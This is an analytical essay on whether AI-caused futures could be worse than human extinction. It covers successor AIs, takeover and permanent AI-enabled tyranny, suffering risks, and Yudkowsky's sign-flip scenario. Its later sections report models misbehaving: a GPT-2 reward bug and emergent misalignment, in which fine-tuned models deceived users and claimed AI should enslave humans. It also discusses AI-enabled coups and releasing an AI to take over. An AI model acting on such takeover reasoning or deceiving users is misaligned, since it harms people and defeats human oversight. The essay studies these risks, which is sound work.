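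This reply, which philosophers call person-affecting, fits the way most people think about having children. But it has trouble with a case from the same book. Suppose we adopt a risky energy policy, and centuries later it causes a disaster that kills thousands of people. The policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have been born without it. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy wasn't worse for any of them. Parfit thought there must still be a moral objection to the policy, other than that it harmed them. Someone who agrees can't dismiss the loss of future people just because it harms nobody. Parfit admitted, though, that he hadn't found the principle to explain the objection.

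Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question the reply on other grounds. Finneron-Burns and another philosopher, Johann Frick, both assume that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing, and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that someone could accept either philosopher's moral theory and still hold that possible people have such a claim. This leaves open whether possible people do have one, and anyone who thinks so also has to explain why the couple with two children did nothing wrong.

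The reply also has less force against Parfit's second group, because the value of a scientific theory needn't depend on anyone being deprived of it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The difference with extinction is that nobody outlives them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the future lives it prevents, and others because humanity is itself valuable and ought to be conserved, like a language or a forest. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity any such value beyond the welfare of future people.

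Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, replacing his war that kills 99 per cent of people with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was the bigger one. The share was 50 per cent in a group reminded of the long-term future, and 77 per cent in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long and wonderful future. Americans answered similarly, from 19 per cent without a prompt to 67 per cent with the wonderful future. So Parfit was right about what most people would answer, but many of them may not have been thinking about the future. Their judgement of extinction also depended on how good the alternative was. None of these groups read about a terrible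 future, which would have been a more useful comparison here.

Much of this dispute matters less when the alternative to extinction is a terrible future. A world where an AI keeps people in permanent misery also lacks the happy descendants and great discoveries that extinction would prevent. Parfit's argument gives us a strong reason to prefer a good future to extinction, but little reason to prefer a miserable one. People who value humanity's existence for its own sake do have a reason to prefer the miserable future, because humanity still exists in it.

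### Instant death, slow death and no more children

The views come apart more clearly if we change how humanity ends. In each of these cases, nothing with any experiences is left afterwards.

| Harm | Painless instant death | Slow death over decades | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and terror | None | Vast | Some, mainly for the last people alive |
| Lost years of life | The most | Fewer | None |
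| People and achievements that never come to be | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End of shared projects | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people have time to finish some |
| Wrong of killing | Yes | Yes, if someone causes the deaths | No |

On equivalence views, an instant death is still very bad unless one accepts Epicurus's argument that the dead aren't badly off. Anyone who accepts it would have to say that killing everyone instantly is bad for nobody, since nobody suffers, and that is a good reason to doubt the argument. An equivalence theorist who rejects it can count all 320 billion lost years of life as a harm. On further-loss views, the loss of humanity's future is an additional harm. Most pro-extinctionists would object to the killing but prefer the empty world that follows it.

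Slow extinction looks much worse than quick extinction because people would suffer for years and know that nobody would come after them, but it also gives them more time. Suppose AI-run industry gradually poisons the planet, and the deaths are spread evenly over forty years. People might then live up to half of the 320 billion years that an instant extinction would take from them. This could be better for the people alive if most of those extra years were tolerable, but it would be worse if they were years of hunger and grief. Someone who calls a fast death a mercy therefore has to show that the lost years would have been bad.

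Suppose instead that everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies peacefully about 120 years later. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome this. On equivalence views, the only bad thing about it is any hardship at the end, when there may be nobody young enough to grow food or look after the old. On further-loss views, it may be nearly as bad as a massacre. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

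AI complicates the case of voluntary extinction. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone it is wrong to have children, and treats the resulting extinction as voluntary. But if a machine could persuade eight billion people of anything, it is hard to call their choice free, and an equivalence theorist could object to the manipulation even though nobody died early.

Schubert and colleagues tested something close to this, a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In Britain, 47 per cent of participants saw a bigger difference between it affecting 80 per cent of people and everyone than between it affecting nobody and 80 per cent. That was twice the share who answered this way when the catastrophe was deadly. In America the share rose only from 19 to 29 per cent, which could have been chance. More people may notice the lost future when there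 are no deaths to think about, but the evidence is mixed.

### If AI systems outlive us

An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might build many more AI systems. These AIs might be the only minds left on Earth. Whether they have experiences, and what their lives are like, could matter more to the value of the future than anything in the table.

It also makes the word "human" ambiguous. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways without clear agreement. Torres cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. If an AI that fit this definition killed and replaced us, humans would not be extinct in their sense. Torres suggests this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone. So two people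 can agree that we must prevent human extinction but disagree about whether this would count as extinction.

If "human" means only our own species, suppose again that the best future within reach is worth 100 and quick extinction followed by nothing is worth 0. How much is quick extinction worth if something follows it?

If the successors have no experiences, their existence adds little or no value. They might build cities and prove theorems, but if only experience matters, their civilisation is worth no more than a universe of paperclips. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable even when nobody is aware of it might put this future a little above 0.

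If humanity's successors have good lives, the future could be worth far more than zero. On the total view, it could be worth more than the best future humans would have had, because there could be so many successors. The way it began would still be very bad, because eight billion people were killed. But on views where the happiness of new lives is no reason to create them, the successors' happiness doesn't make up for any of the loss.

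If the successors' lives are terrible, the future is far below 0 on almost any view. This includes equivalence views, because the successors would exist and suffer, even though their suffering isn't part of what makes *human* extinction bad. Such a future would also disappoint the pro-extinctionists who wanted suffering to end.

If we know only that humans have died out, we know very little about where that future belongs on the scale. Nobody could be sure beforehand which successors we would get. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90 per cent chance that they have no experiences (worth 0), a 5 per cent chance of good lives worth 50, and a 5 per cent chance of terrible lives worth −1,000. The average is 2.5 minus 50, or −47.5. If the terrible lives were worth −50, the average would be 0. A small chance of terrible lives can therefore make the average negative if those lives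 are bad enough. This is why someone who expects a quick extinction to be followed by nothing should ask what the AI will do next.

### The case for successors and Hendrycks's attack on it

People who would welcome AI successors have different reasons. The utilitarian argument is that pleasure and pain matter equally whoever feels them, so if a computer program can be happy, its happiness counts as much as ours. Programs might also be capable of much greater happiness than people and need fewer resources to achieve it. A universe full of happy programs would then be better than one full of people.

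Others value intelligence or evolutionary progress rather than happiness. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that "we should not resist succession". This is a much weaker case. Evolution has produced parasites as well as people, so coming next in evolution doesn't make something good. A very intelligent successor might also have no experiences, or terrible ones.

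Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, attacks both groups in the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), but he thinks the utilitarians are the greater danger. He builds on an old objection to utilitarianism, the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more pleasure from everything than we do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything and leave us to starve. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could become real utility monsters, and that total utilitarianism would then recommend that we replace ourselves with them. Most people find this appalling, and he takes that as a reason to reject the theory.

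Hendrycks also thinks the people who find extinction acceptable have influence. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks concedes that the leading figures he names may not want extinction, but he worries that they would risk it. For example, if the public voted to keep AI systems under human control for good, a utilitarian might see a vast loss of future happiness and be tempted to release an AI that could take over.

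Hendrycks is unimpressed by compromises. As he describes it, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital beings with an enormous capacity for well-being and 0.01 per cent to humans. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01 per cent of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is ten million stars. But he is right that the offer is only as good as our ability to enforce it, and that a strict utilitarian who had to choose between humans and happier AIs would choose the AIs.

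His objection is strong against the view that only total happiness matters, but much weaker against the more modest claim that a successor's happiness matters too. A large family might get far more joy out of a house than the lonely man who owns it, but that doesn't entitle them to kill him for it. In the same way, we can think that a future of happy AIs is better than an empty one and still think that nobody may kill eight billion people to bring it about.

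Utilitarians also have reasons to oppose an AI takeover. An AI that escaped human control might not care about anyone's happiness, including that of other AIs, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems can be happy. Someone who wants a universe full of happy minds would therefore be foolish to let the first AI that escapes take over. This doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, because a utilitarian who was confident about a particular AI's values might still take the risk.

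Hendrycks recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Under Eigenism, parents may put their children before strangers, and humans may put humanity before AIs. The theory still allows some concern for AIs, and most people would be more comfortable with what it implies about replacement than with what utilitarianism implies. But it discounts AIs' pain as well as their happiness. If an AI killed us all and then created a trillion minds in agony, those minds might have almost no connection to us, so their suffering could count for very little. Someone who thinks such a future would be far worse than an empty universe can't discount the welfare of those minds so heavily.

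## Surviving without power: captivity, dependence and permanent tyranny

AI systems could take control without wiping out humanity, and people might then live on for thousands of years without deciding anything important. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a future in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He counts this as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a collapse that humanity never recovers from.

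A future of "little or no value" is near the zero point, not far below it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, goes further and suggests that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse.

According to an EA Forum entry, Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of the people involved want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example of an enforced dystopia. A desired dystopia could be quite pleasant to live in, so it is a poor candidate for a fate worse than death.

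### Comfortable captivity

In the comfortable human zoo scenario, AI systems take over without killing anyone and look after people as well as a good owner looks after a dog. These people's lives pass all three tests for a life worth living, because they enjoy their days, want to go on living, and wouldn't choose to sleep through the rest of their lives.

Even if captives enjoyed their lives, those lives might lack something important. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give us any experiences we liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. That is some evidence that enjoyment isn't enough, but Nozick's alternative to the machine was an ordinary life, so their refusal doesn't show that captivity would be worse than death.

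A different objection comes from the republican account of freedom in political philosophy. On this account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. People in the care of AI systems would be in that position permanently. Not everyone finds this alarming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an article by Morgan Luck on "why being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad".

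The republican objection is most convincing as a warning about what could happen later. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a comfortable captivity is worth 5, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the keepers turn cruel and the future is worth −1,000. The expected value of captivity is 4.95 minus 10, or about −5. So a captivity that nearly always goes well could still be worse in expectation than extinction, although the lives in it would be good while the keepers stayed kind.

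People kept as exhibits might fare worse than people kept as dependants. An AI that wants an accurate specimen of life in the 2020s might preserve wars and deaths, and leave people with toothache that an AI concerned for their welfare would cure. Even so, a faithful copy of ordinary human life would be about as good as ordinary human life, which most people think is worth living.

A zoo might also hold very few people. If an AI killed eight billion people and kept five hundred, it would have done nearly all the harm of extinction. The outcome would be slightly better or worse than killing everyone, depending on how well those five hundred and their descendants lived.

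### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms pay wages because they need people's work, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend.

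If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this arrangement breaks down. A firm that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Wages might rise for a while as the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. When people have less money, firms have less reason to produce things for them.

A state funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less need for educated, healthy or contented citizens. On culture, Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology that depends on human followers can do only limited damage, because a community it ruins can no longer spread it. AI systems could keep a destructive ideology going without any human followers.

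Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government might tax the AI companies to give everyone an income. People could then afford to eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

How bad disempowerment would be depends on how far it goes. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people stay rich, or even get richer, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. This would waste most of humanity's potential, though life might be no worse than today. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't understand or influence.

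Comparing people to farmed cattle is slightly misleading. Farmers keep cattle in bad conditions because it is profitable, but if the economy had no use for people, there would be no reason to keep them at all. Neglect is more likely to kill people than to keep them alive in misery.

Countries that depend on oil income give some idea of how a state behaves when it doesn't need its citizens' work. Citizens of Qatar have little say over their government, but they pay no income tax and are among the richest people in the world. Equatorial Guinea also has a lot of oil, but most of its people are poor. So a government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well, but they have little protection if it treats them badly. Neither country shows what would happen if the police and the army didn't need people either.

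Things might not get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a depression or a public revolt could interrupt it while people still had some power.

Even if gradual disempowerment ended in extinction, it could be better than a quick extinction today. Suppose people have sixty more good years, then twenty years of hunger, and then die out. For someone who lives through all eighty years, a sudden death at the start would be better only if each hungry year were more than three times as bad as each good year was good. Children born in the last twenty years would get only the bad years, and their lives could easily contain more bad than good.

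### How AI could make a tyranny permanent

A person or regime that controls powerful AI could also use it to rule everyone else. People have always been able to hope that a tyranny would end. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons tyrannies end.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the main twentieth-century cases of tyranny ending or easing in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Hitler's regime lost a war and fell after less than thirteen years in power. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

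Caplan thinks a tyranny can last only if it solves the problem of succession. In his view, past regimes fell behind freer countries when they kept their future leaders ignorant of them, but some future leaders who were allowed to learn about those countries stopped believing in the system.

AI might solve the problem of succession by making heirs unnecessary. Medical advances could keep a ruler alive for centuries, or the ruler could hand power to an AI system with orders to carry on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of someone's values and run institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human heirs drift away from their instructions, but a computer can keep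 the statement unchanged by storing many copies and repairing any that differ from the rest.

Revolt would also become harder. A government with enough AI might detect unrest and stop it before it spread, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did the work. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detectors could help a regime keep out officials who weren't true believers.

Perhaps the biggest change is that a ruler would no longer need willing soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse to shoot or can join a coup. AI systems under the ruler's control wouldn't do either, nor would they take bribes or build followings of their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly argues that a small group with enough AI wouldn't have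 to win over thousands of people to seize power, and that it might secretly build AI systems loyal to it.

That leaves defeat by a foreign power, which can't happen to a regime that rules the whole world. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, even when it is meant to prevent other catastrophes. This is a problem for people who want strong international controls on AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in under that plan as medium, compared with high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone.

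A permanent tyranny would still be hard to set up. The ruler would have to keep control of the AI, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Technology can also help rebels, as encrypted messages do now. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5 per cent. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a regime can last a thousand years without being perpetual.

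### Better red than dead

The closest precedent for this comparison is the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be red than dead. In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about it in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. Russell wanted both sides to disarm. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought the West should give up its nuclear weapons anyway, even at the risk of communist rule, because a nuclear war might kill everyone. He reasoned that oppressive empires had softened or fallen before and a communist one probably would too, whereas nobody could undo extinction.

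Hook replied that survival isn't the highest good, and that people who will do anything to stay alive will end up betraying everything they care about. He also thought that if the West was prepared to fight, it would probably avoid both war and communism. In a book on the atom bomb published the same year, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated totalitarian rule as a threat equal to the bomb, because the bomb could destroy all life and totalitarian rule could destroy any life worth living. He thought free people might have to risk the bomb to escape total domination.

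Hook's position doesn't depend on the claim that life under communism is worse than death. Suppose a free life is worth 100, life under Soviet rule is worth 30 and death is worth 0. A policy of resistance with a 20 per cent chance of extinction and an 80 per cent chance of freedom has an expected value of 80, well above the 30 for life under Soviet rule. Someone with these values would risk nuclear war but would still choose Soviet rule over certain death.

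Similar reasoning could affect decisions about AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Officials could accept that risk if they thought a rival's rule would be much worse than freedom, even if they didn't think it would be worse than extinction. Rendall and colleagues add that winning the race wouldn't guarantee freedom, because an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

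### What lock-in does to the hope of recovery

The sums above include only the people alive at the time, but Russell's point about recovery depends on later generations. Suppose those generations are worth 1,000 in total if they are free and 0 if they live under tyranny. If there is a 90 per cent chance that freedom eventually returns, giving in is worth 30 plus 900, or 930. Resistance has an 80 per cent chance of securing 1,100, which is worth 880, so Russell's policy of giving in is slightly better.

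If a regime with AI could cut the chance of recovery to 10 per cent, giving in would be worth only 130, and resistance would be much better. Lock-in therefore greatly weakens Russell's argument, but 130 is still more than 0. When tyranny is certain and the lives under it are worth living, survival is better than extinction even if freedom never returns.

If life under a tyranny is worth less than zero, however, every extra year of it makes the future worse. This example counts each year of tyranny as −1 and each year of freedom as +1 over the next million years, and assumes that freedom follows when the regime falls. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts fifty years on average, so the million years are worth about 999,900. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the tyranny takes up about 632,000 years on average, and the total is about −264,000. The hope of recovery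 is therefore an excellent reason to survive the first regime, but not the second.

Freedom might not follow. Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says a dystopia is only a "dark age" if humanity still has all its chances of success when it ends. It is an existential catastrophe if humanity is by then much more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential. Caplan's thousand-year regime could be either.

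Recovery also does nothing for people who don't live to see it. A woman who spends her whole life in a labour camp gains nothing if the camp closes a century after her death. If the happiness of new people is no reason to create them, later free generations can't make up for what she went through, and there is much less reason to endure a terrible regime for the sake of what might come after it.

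### Lives under past tyrannies

Whether life under a permanent tyranny would be worse than death is partly a factual question, and past tyrannies are the best evidence available. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* says that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Many of them starved or died in camps, and their last months or years were probably worse than death.

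But far more than 100 million people lived under these governments, and most were never in a camp. They were afraid of the police and careful about what they said, but they also fell in love, brought up children and enjoyed holidays. East Germany built a wall to stop its citizens from leaving, which shows that many of them thought life was better elsewhere but doesn't show that they would rather have been dead.

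Even people who risked their lives to escape didn't necessarily think life at home was worse than death. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of being shot at the border need only think that life at home is worth less than 90 per cent of the life they hope to have abroad. If they thought it was worse than death, they would go even if certain to be shot.

The worst cases are harder to judge. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that suicide was rare in the camps, partly because prisoners were too taken up with hunger and cold to think about it. By the preference test, this might suggest that their lives were still better than death. But some prisoners were too exhausted to want anything, and others stayed alive in the hope of liberation or to tell the world what had happened, reasons that would disappear under a regime that could never fall.

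A tyrant with AI might also treat people better or worse than past tyrants did. Caplan argues that past regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with AI servants would have less reason to do this and might leave people alone. But past rulers also had some reason to keep most people alive and healthy, because they needed workers and soldiers, and a ruler with AI wouldn't need human ones. People's lives would then depend largely on what the ruler wanted, and a ruler who enjoyed cruelty could make them far worse than most lives under Stalin or Mao.

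The record suggests that most lives under a permanent regime like the later Soviet Union would be worth living, and that most lives under a permanent regime of camps wouldn't be, so it doesn't support the claim that tyranny as such is worse than death. A regime between these two might have a small number of unbearable lives among many tolerable ones. Whether that would be worse than death depends on how much weight we give to the worst off.

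### Freedom and dignity against survival

Someone could accept all this and still think extinction is better because freedom and dignity matter more than how life feels. People have often chosen to die rather than submit, and it would be arrogant to say they were wrong about their own lives. A person can reasonably find a life of obedience humiliating, however comfortable it is.

Making that choice for everyone else is much harder. The ancient historian Josephus wrote that, after a long Jewish revolt, the defenders of the fortress of Masada decided to die rather than become slaves of the Romans. The men killed their wives and children and then one another, 960 people in all. Modern historians doubt parts of the story, but in his account two women and five children hid underground and survived. They evidently didn't agree that death was better, and nobody knows how many of the others would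 have hidden if they could.

Choosing extinction on grounds of dignity would mean making the Masada decision for eight billion people, including small children and people who would rather live under any government than die. This would itself be an extreme form of domination, since it would take away everyone's power to decide whether their own life was worth living. Most people who die fighting a tyrant also hope that others will be free afterwards, which would be impossible if everyone were dead.

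The argument from dignity better supports leaving people a way out. If captives could refuse to go on living or to have children, those who found captivity unbearable could escape it without deciding for everyone else. A regime that denied people even this choice would be much worse than one that only took away their vote.

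## How advanced AI could cause extreme suffering

Most lives under a permanent tyranny might still be worth living. A future far worse than extinction would require severe suffering on a large scale. It isn't obvious what would cause this, since an AI that didn't care about us would have no more reason to torture us than a builder has to torture the ants on a building site. People who study s-risks have proposed four main ways AI could cause such suffering: as a by-product of useful work, through a near miss in giving an AI human values, through threats, and through cruel people who control AI.

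### Suffering as a by-product

Sotala and Gloor (2017) suggest in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that an AI needing billions of robots or worker programs might build pain into them to steer them away from harm. Pain probably evolved in animals because it does this, and it may be the simplest way to do it. If the AI didn't care how its workers felt, it wouldn't look for a kinder design.

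These workers might get no pleasure to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away in fear, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that only wanted its workers to do their jobs could benefit from their fear but might have little reason to encourage play.

Competition between companies could have a similar effect without any AI takeover. Bostrom imagines an economy run by copies of human minds, in which anxious minds might work harder than happy ones. Companies with anxious workers would then drive out the rest, even if nobody liked the result. The economist Robin Hanson expects these copies to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument works only if happiness happens to be good for business.

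Research is another possible source of suffering. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail for them to have experiences, put them through wars and bereavements, and then delete them. To estimate how common other civilisations are, it might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the animals that starved or were eaten.

The number of sufferers could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered, there would be 10¹⁶ sufferers, over a million times the number of people alive today.

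Even an AI with a kind goal might create worker programs that suffer. If its makers had told it to care only about humans, it could ignore the programs' pain. If its goal was to maximise total happiness, it might decide that designing painless workers wasn't worth the delay. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in colonising space. At that rate, a year spent designing painless workers would mean losing about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives.

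For this to happen, digital minds must be useful, some of them must feel pain, the people or AIs in charge must be ignorant of the pain or indifferent to it, and someone must make a vast number of copies. Copying on that scale is plausible because programs are cheap to copy. Indifference is also plausible, since people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and few of them wished the animals any harm.

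The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a computer program can feel anything. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, explain that machines can be conscious only if consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. Biological essentialists think that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, advanced AI could cause suffering as a by-product only in workers made of living tissue. Fernandez and colleagues lean against this view, though they think today's AI systems are probably not conscious. They think the worst mistake society could make is to believe that conscious AIs are not conscious, because it might then inflict more suffering than it now inflicts on animals. They recommend that nobody build conscious AI on purpose.

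Even if programs can suffer, the useful ones might not. The philosopher David Pearce has argued for minds that feel only different degrees of pleasure, so that a worker would leave a damaged machine because staying felt less good, not because it hurt. A superintelligent AI might also find that its best workers had no experiences at all. An indifferent AI would probably still create some suffering programs by accident if very simple programs can suffer, but such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires a complicated picture of oneself.

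### The near miss

If an AI's goal is for people to exist and live in a certain way, a mistake about how they should live could be worse for them than indifference, because the AI would keep them alive. An AI that aims only to make paperclips would have no reason to do so. Suppose developers taught an AI that human life is precious but forgot to teach it that pain can make life not worth living. It might then keep every dying patient alive and conscious forever.

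In a near miss, an AI has almost the right values, but the remaining error leads to a worse outcome than if the AI were indifferent to human values. The error might come from human values themselves. Sotala and Gloor point out that some people in Victorian London opposed pain relief in childbirth because they thought it could cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned human values from the historical record might give this kind of concern too much weight. Many people today also want criminals to suffer. An AI that learned this wish, but not the belief that punishment should end, could make prisoners suffer forever.

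Probably no one will get an AI's values this close to human ones. Even if someone did, most errors wouldn't cause agony. An AI that understood everything about us except humour might create a very dull world, but it would have no reason to create a painful one. To cause agony, an error would have to affect how much people suffer and either go unnoticed in testing or appear afterwards.

### One sign away from the worst outcome

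Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on hyperexistential risk describes the smallest possible error of this kind. Suppose researchers write down V, a function that scores every possible future by how good it is by human standards, and build an AI that seeks the highest score. If a fault puts a minus sign in front of V, the AI will seek the lowest score instead. Some futures score lower than human extinction, so the AI will pursue the worst of those rather than kill everyone, using the same knowledge that would have helped it find the best future.

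V, a full description of what we value, is dangerous even if its sign never changes. Anyone who wants to extort something from this AI can look for the future with the lowest score and threaten to bring it about.

Yudkowsky considers a patch that gives the AI the goal U = V + W. Under the extra term W, the worst possible outcome is for a particular meaningless number to appear on a piece of paper. The number is 17 more than the SHA256 hash of the word "Nopenopenope" (a hash is a very long number that a computer calculates from a text). If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with paper bearing this number, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper instead of harming people.

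He thinks the patch fails because the AI would remove it. The AI's goal ranks the paper as the worst possible thing, and that ranking is the only reason anyone would make the paper. The AI can therefore prevent the paper from being made by building a successor without W. That successor would have only V, so a flipped sign would again lead to the worst future for us.

One could try to repair the patch by choosing an event that nobody else cares about but that would happen at least once anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because its successor could prevent the event. But W would need careful weighting, because too much weight would lead the AI to spend all its effort preventing a trivial event and neglect everything people value.

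Yudkowsky proposes not giving the AI information about which outcomes are worse than death. He recommends that the first powerful AIs carry out limited tasks and avoid effects their operators haven't approved. Such an AI doesn't need a description of torture to avoid causing it. If it learns from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

The table shows how this would work, using invented scores. A faulty AI chooses whichever future has the highest score in its column.

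| Future | V, working properly | V, sign flipped | V + W, sign flipped | Death and worse merged, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mass torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A universe full of the paper | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

With the merged label, the faulty AI would not rank torment above paperclips. It would probably bring about whichever outcome was easiest, and killing people is easier than keeping them alive in agony. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a fault might still lead such an AI to the worst futures in some less obvious way.

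He doesn't demand this much distance from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks it is impossible. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 is a small change away from one that gives −34. All we can do is try to prevent the change. Designs that would cause fates worse than death are rarer, so he thinks we can keep well away from them.

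Developers therefore shouldn't try to teach an early AI everything people value. A reader of the entry doubted that they could teach it only what people want and not what they want to avoid. To learn that someone values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that state with being in pain, so it learns about both.

Another reader raised a more serious objection. An AI that treats death and everything worse as equally bad would have no preference between letting everyone die and letting everyone suffer forever. It also wouldn't help a patient in agony who was begging to die.

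The objection is strong against putting such an AI permanently in charge of the world, because it would probably face choices like the patient's eventually. It is weaker against an AI that does limited jobs for people who can make these choices themselves. The remedy protects against faults and threats but sacrifices good judgement in situations that are already terrible, so its value depends on which problem is more likely. Yudkowsky recommended the remedy only for early systems.

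Sotala and Gloor suggest a different safeguard, a simpler "fallback goal" that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. The fallback goal might be to buy time while people work out what went wrong. They warn that it shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because rival AIs could then get their way by threatening to cause it.

### From the GPT-2 bug to emergent misalignment

A real sign error occurred in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model (training the finished model further to change how it behaves). People judged samples of the model's writing, and the researchers rewarded the model for text that people would rate highly. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward.

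According to OpenAI's account, a reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of another term, meant to keep the writing close to ordinary language, so the model continued to write fluent English. The people rating the text had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it finished.

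The bug supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Competent people made a sign error, and the model produced exactly what their instructions had described as worst. But GPT-2 could only write text, and the researchers noticed the fault as soon as they looked and could fix the code and start again. A similar fault in a much more powerful AI would be a catastrophe only if nobody noticed it until the system could no longer be stopped.

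More recent experiments have produced malicious behaviour without a sign error. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The paper's abstract reports that, on subjects unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived users and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their 2026 follow-up in *Nature* reported misaligned answers in up to 50 per cent of cases.

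The change disappeared when the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone didn't cause it. The change seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the character of the person writing the code. A model that learns to trick users may pick up other traits that usually go with trickery in its training text.

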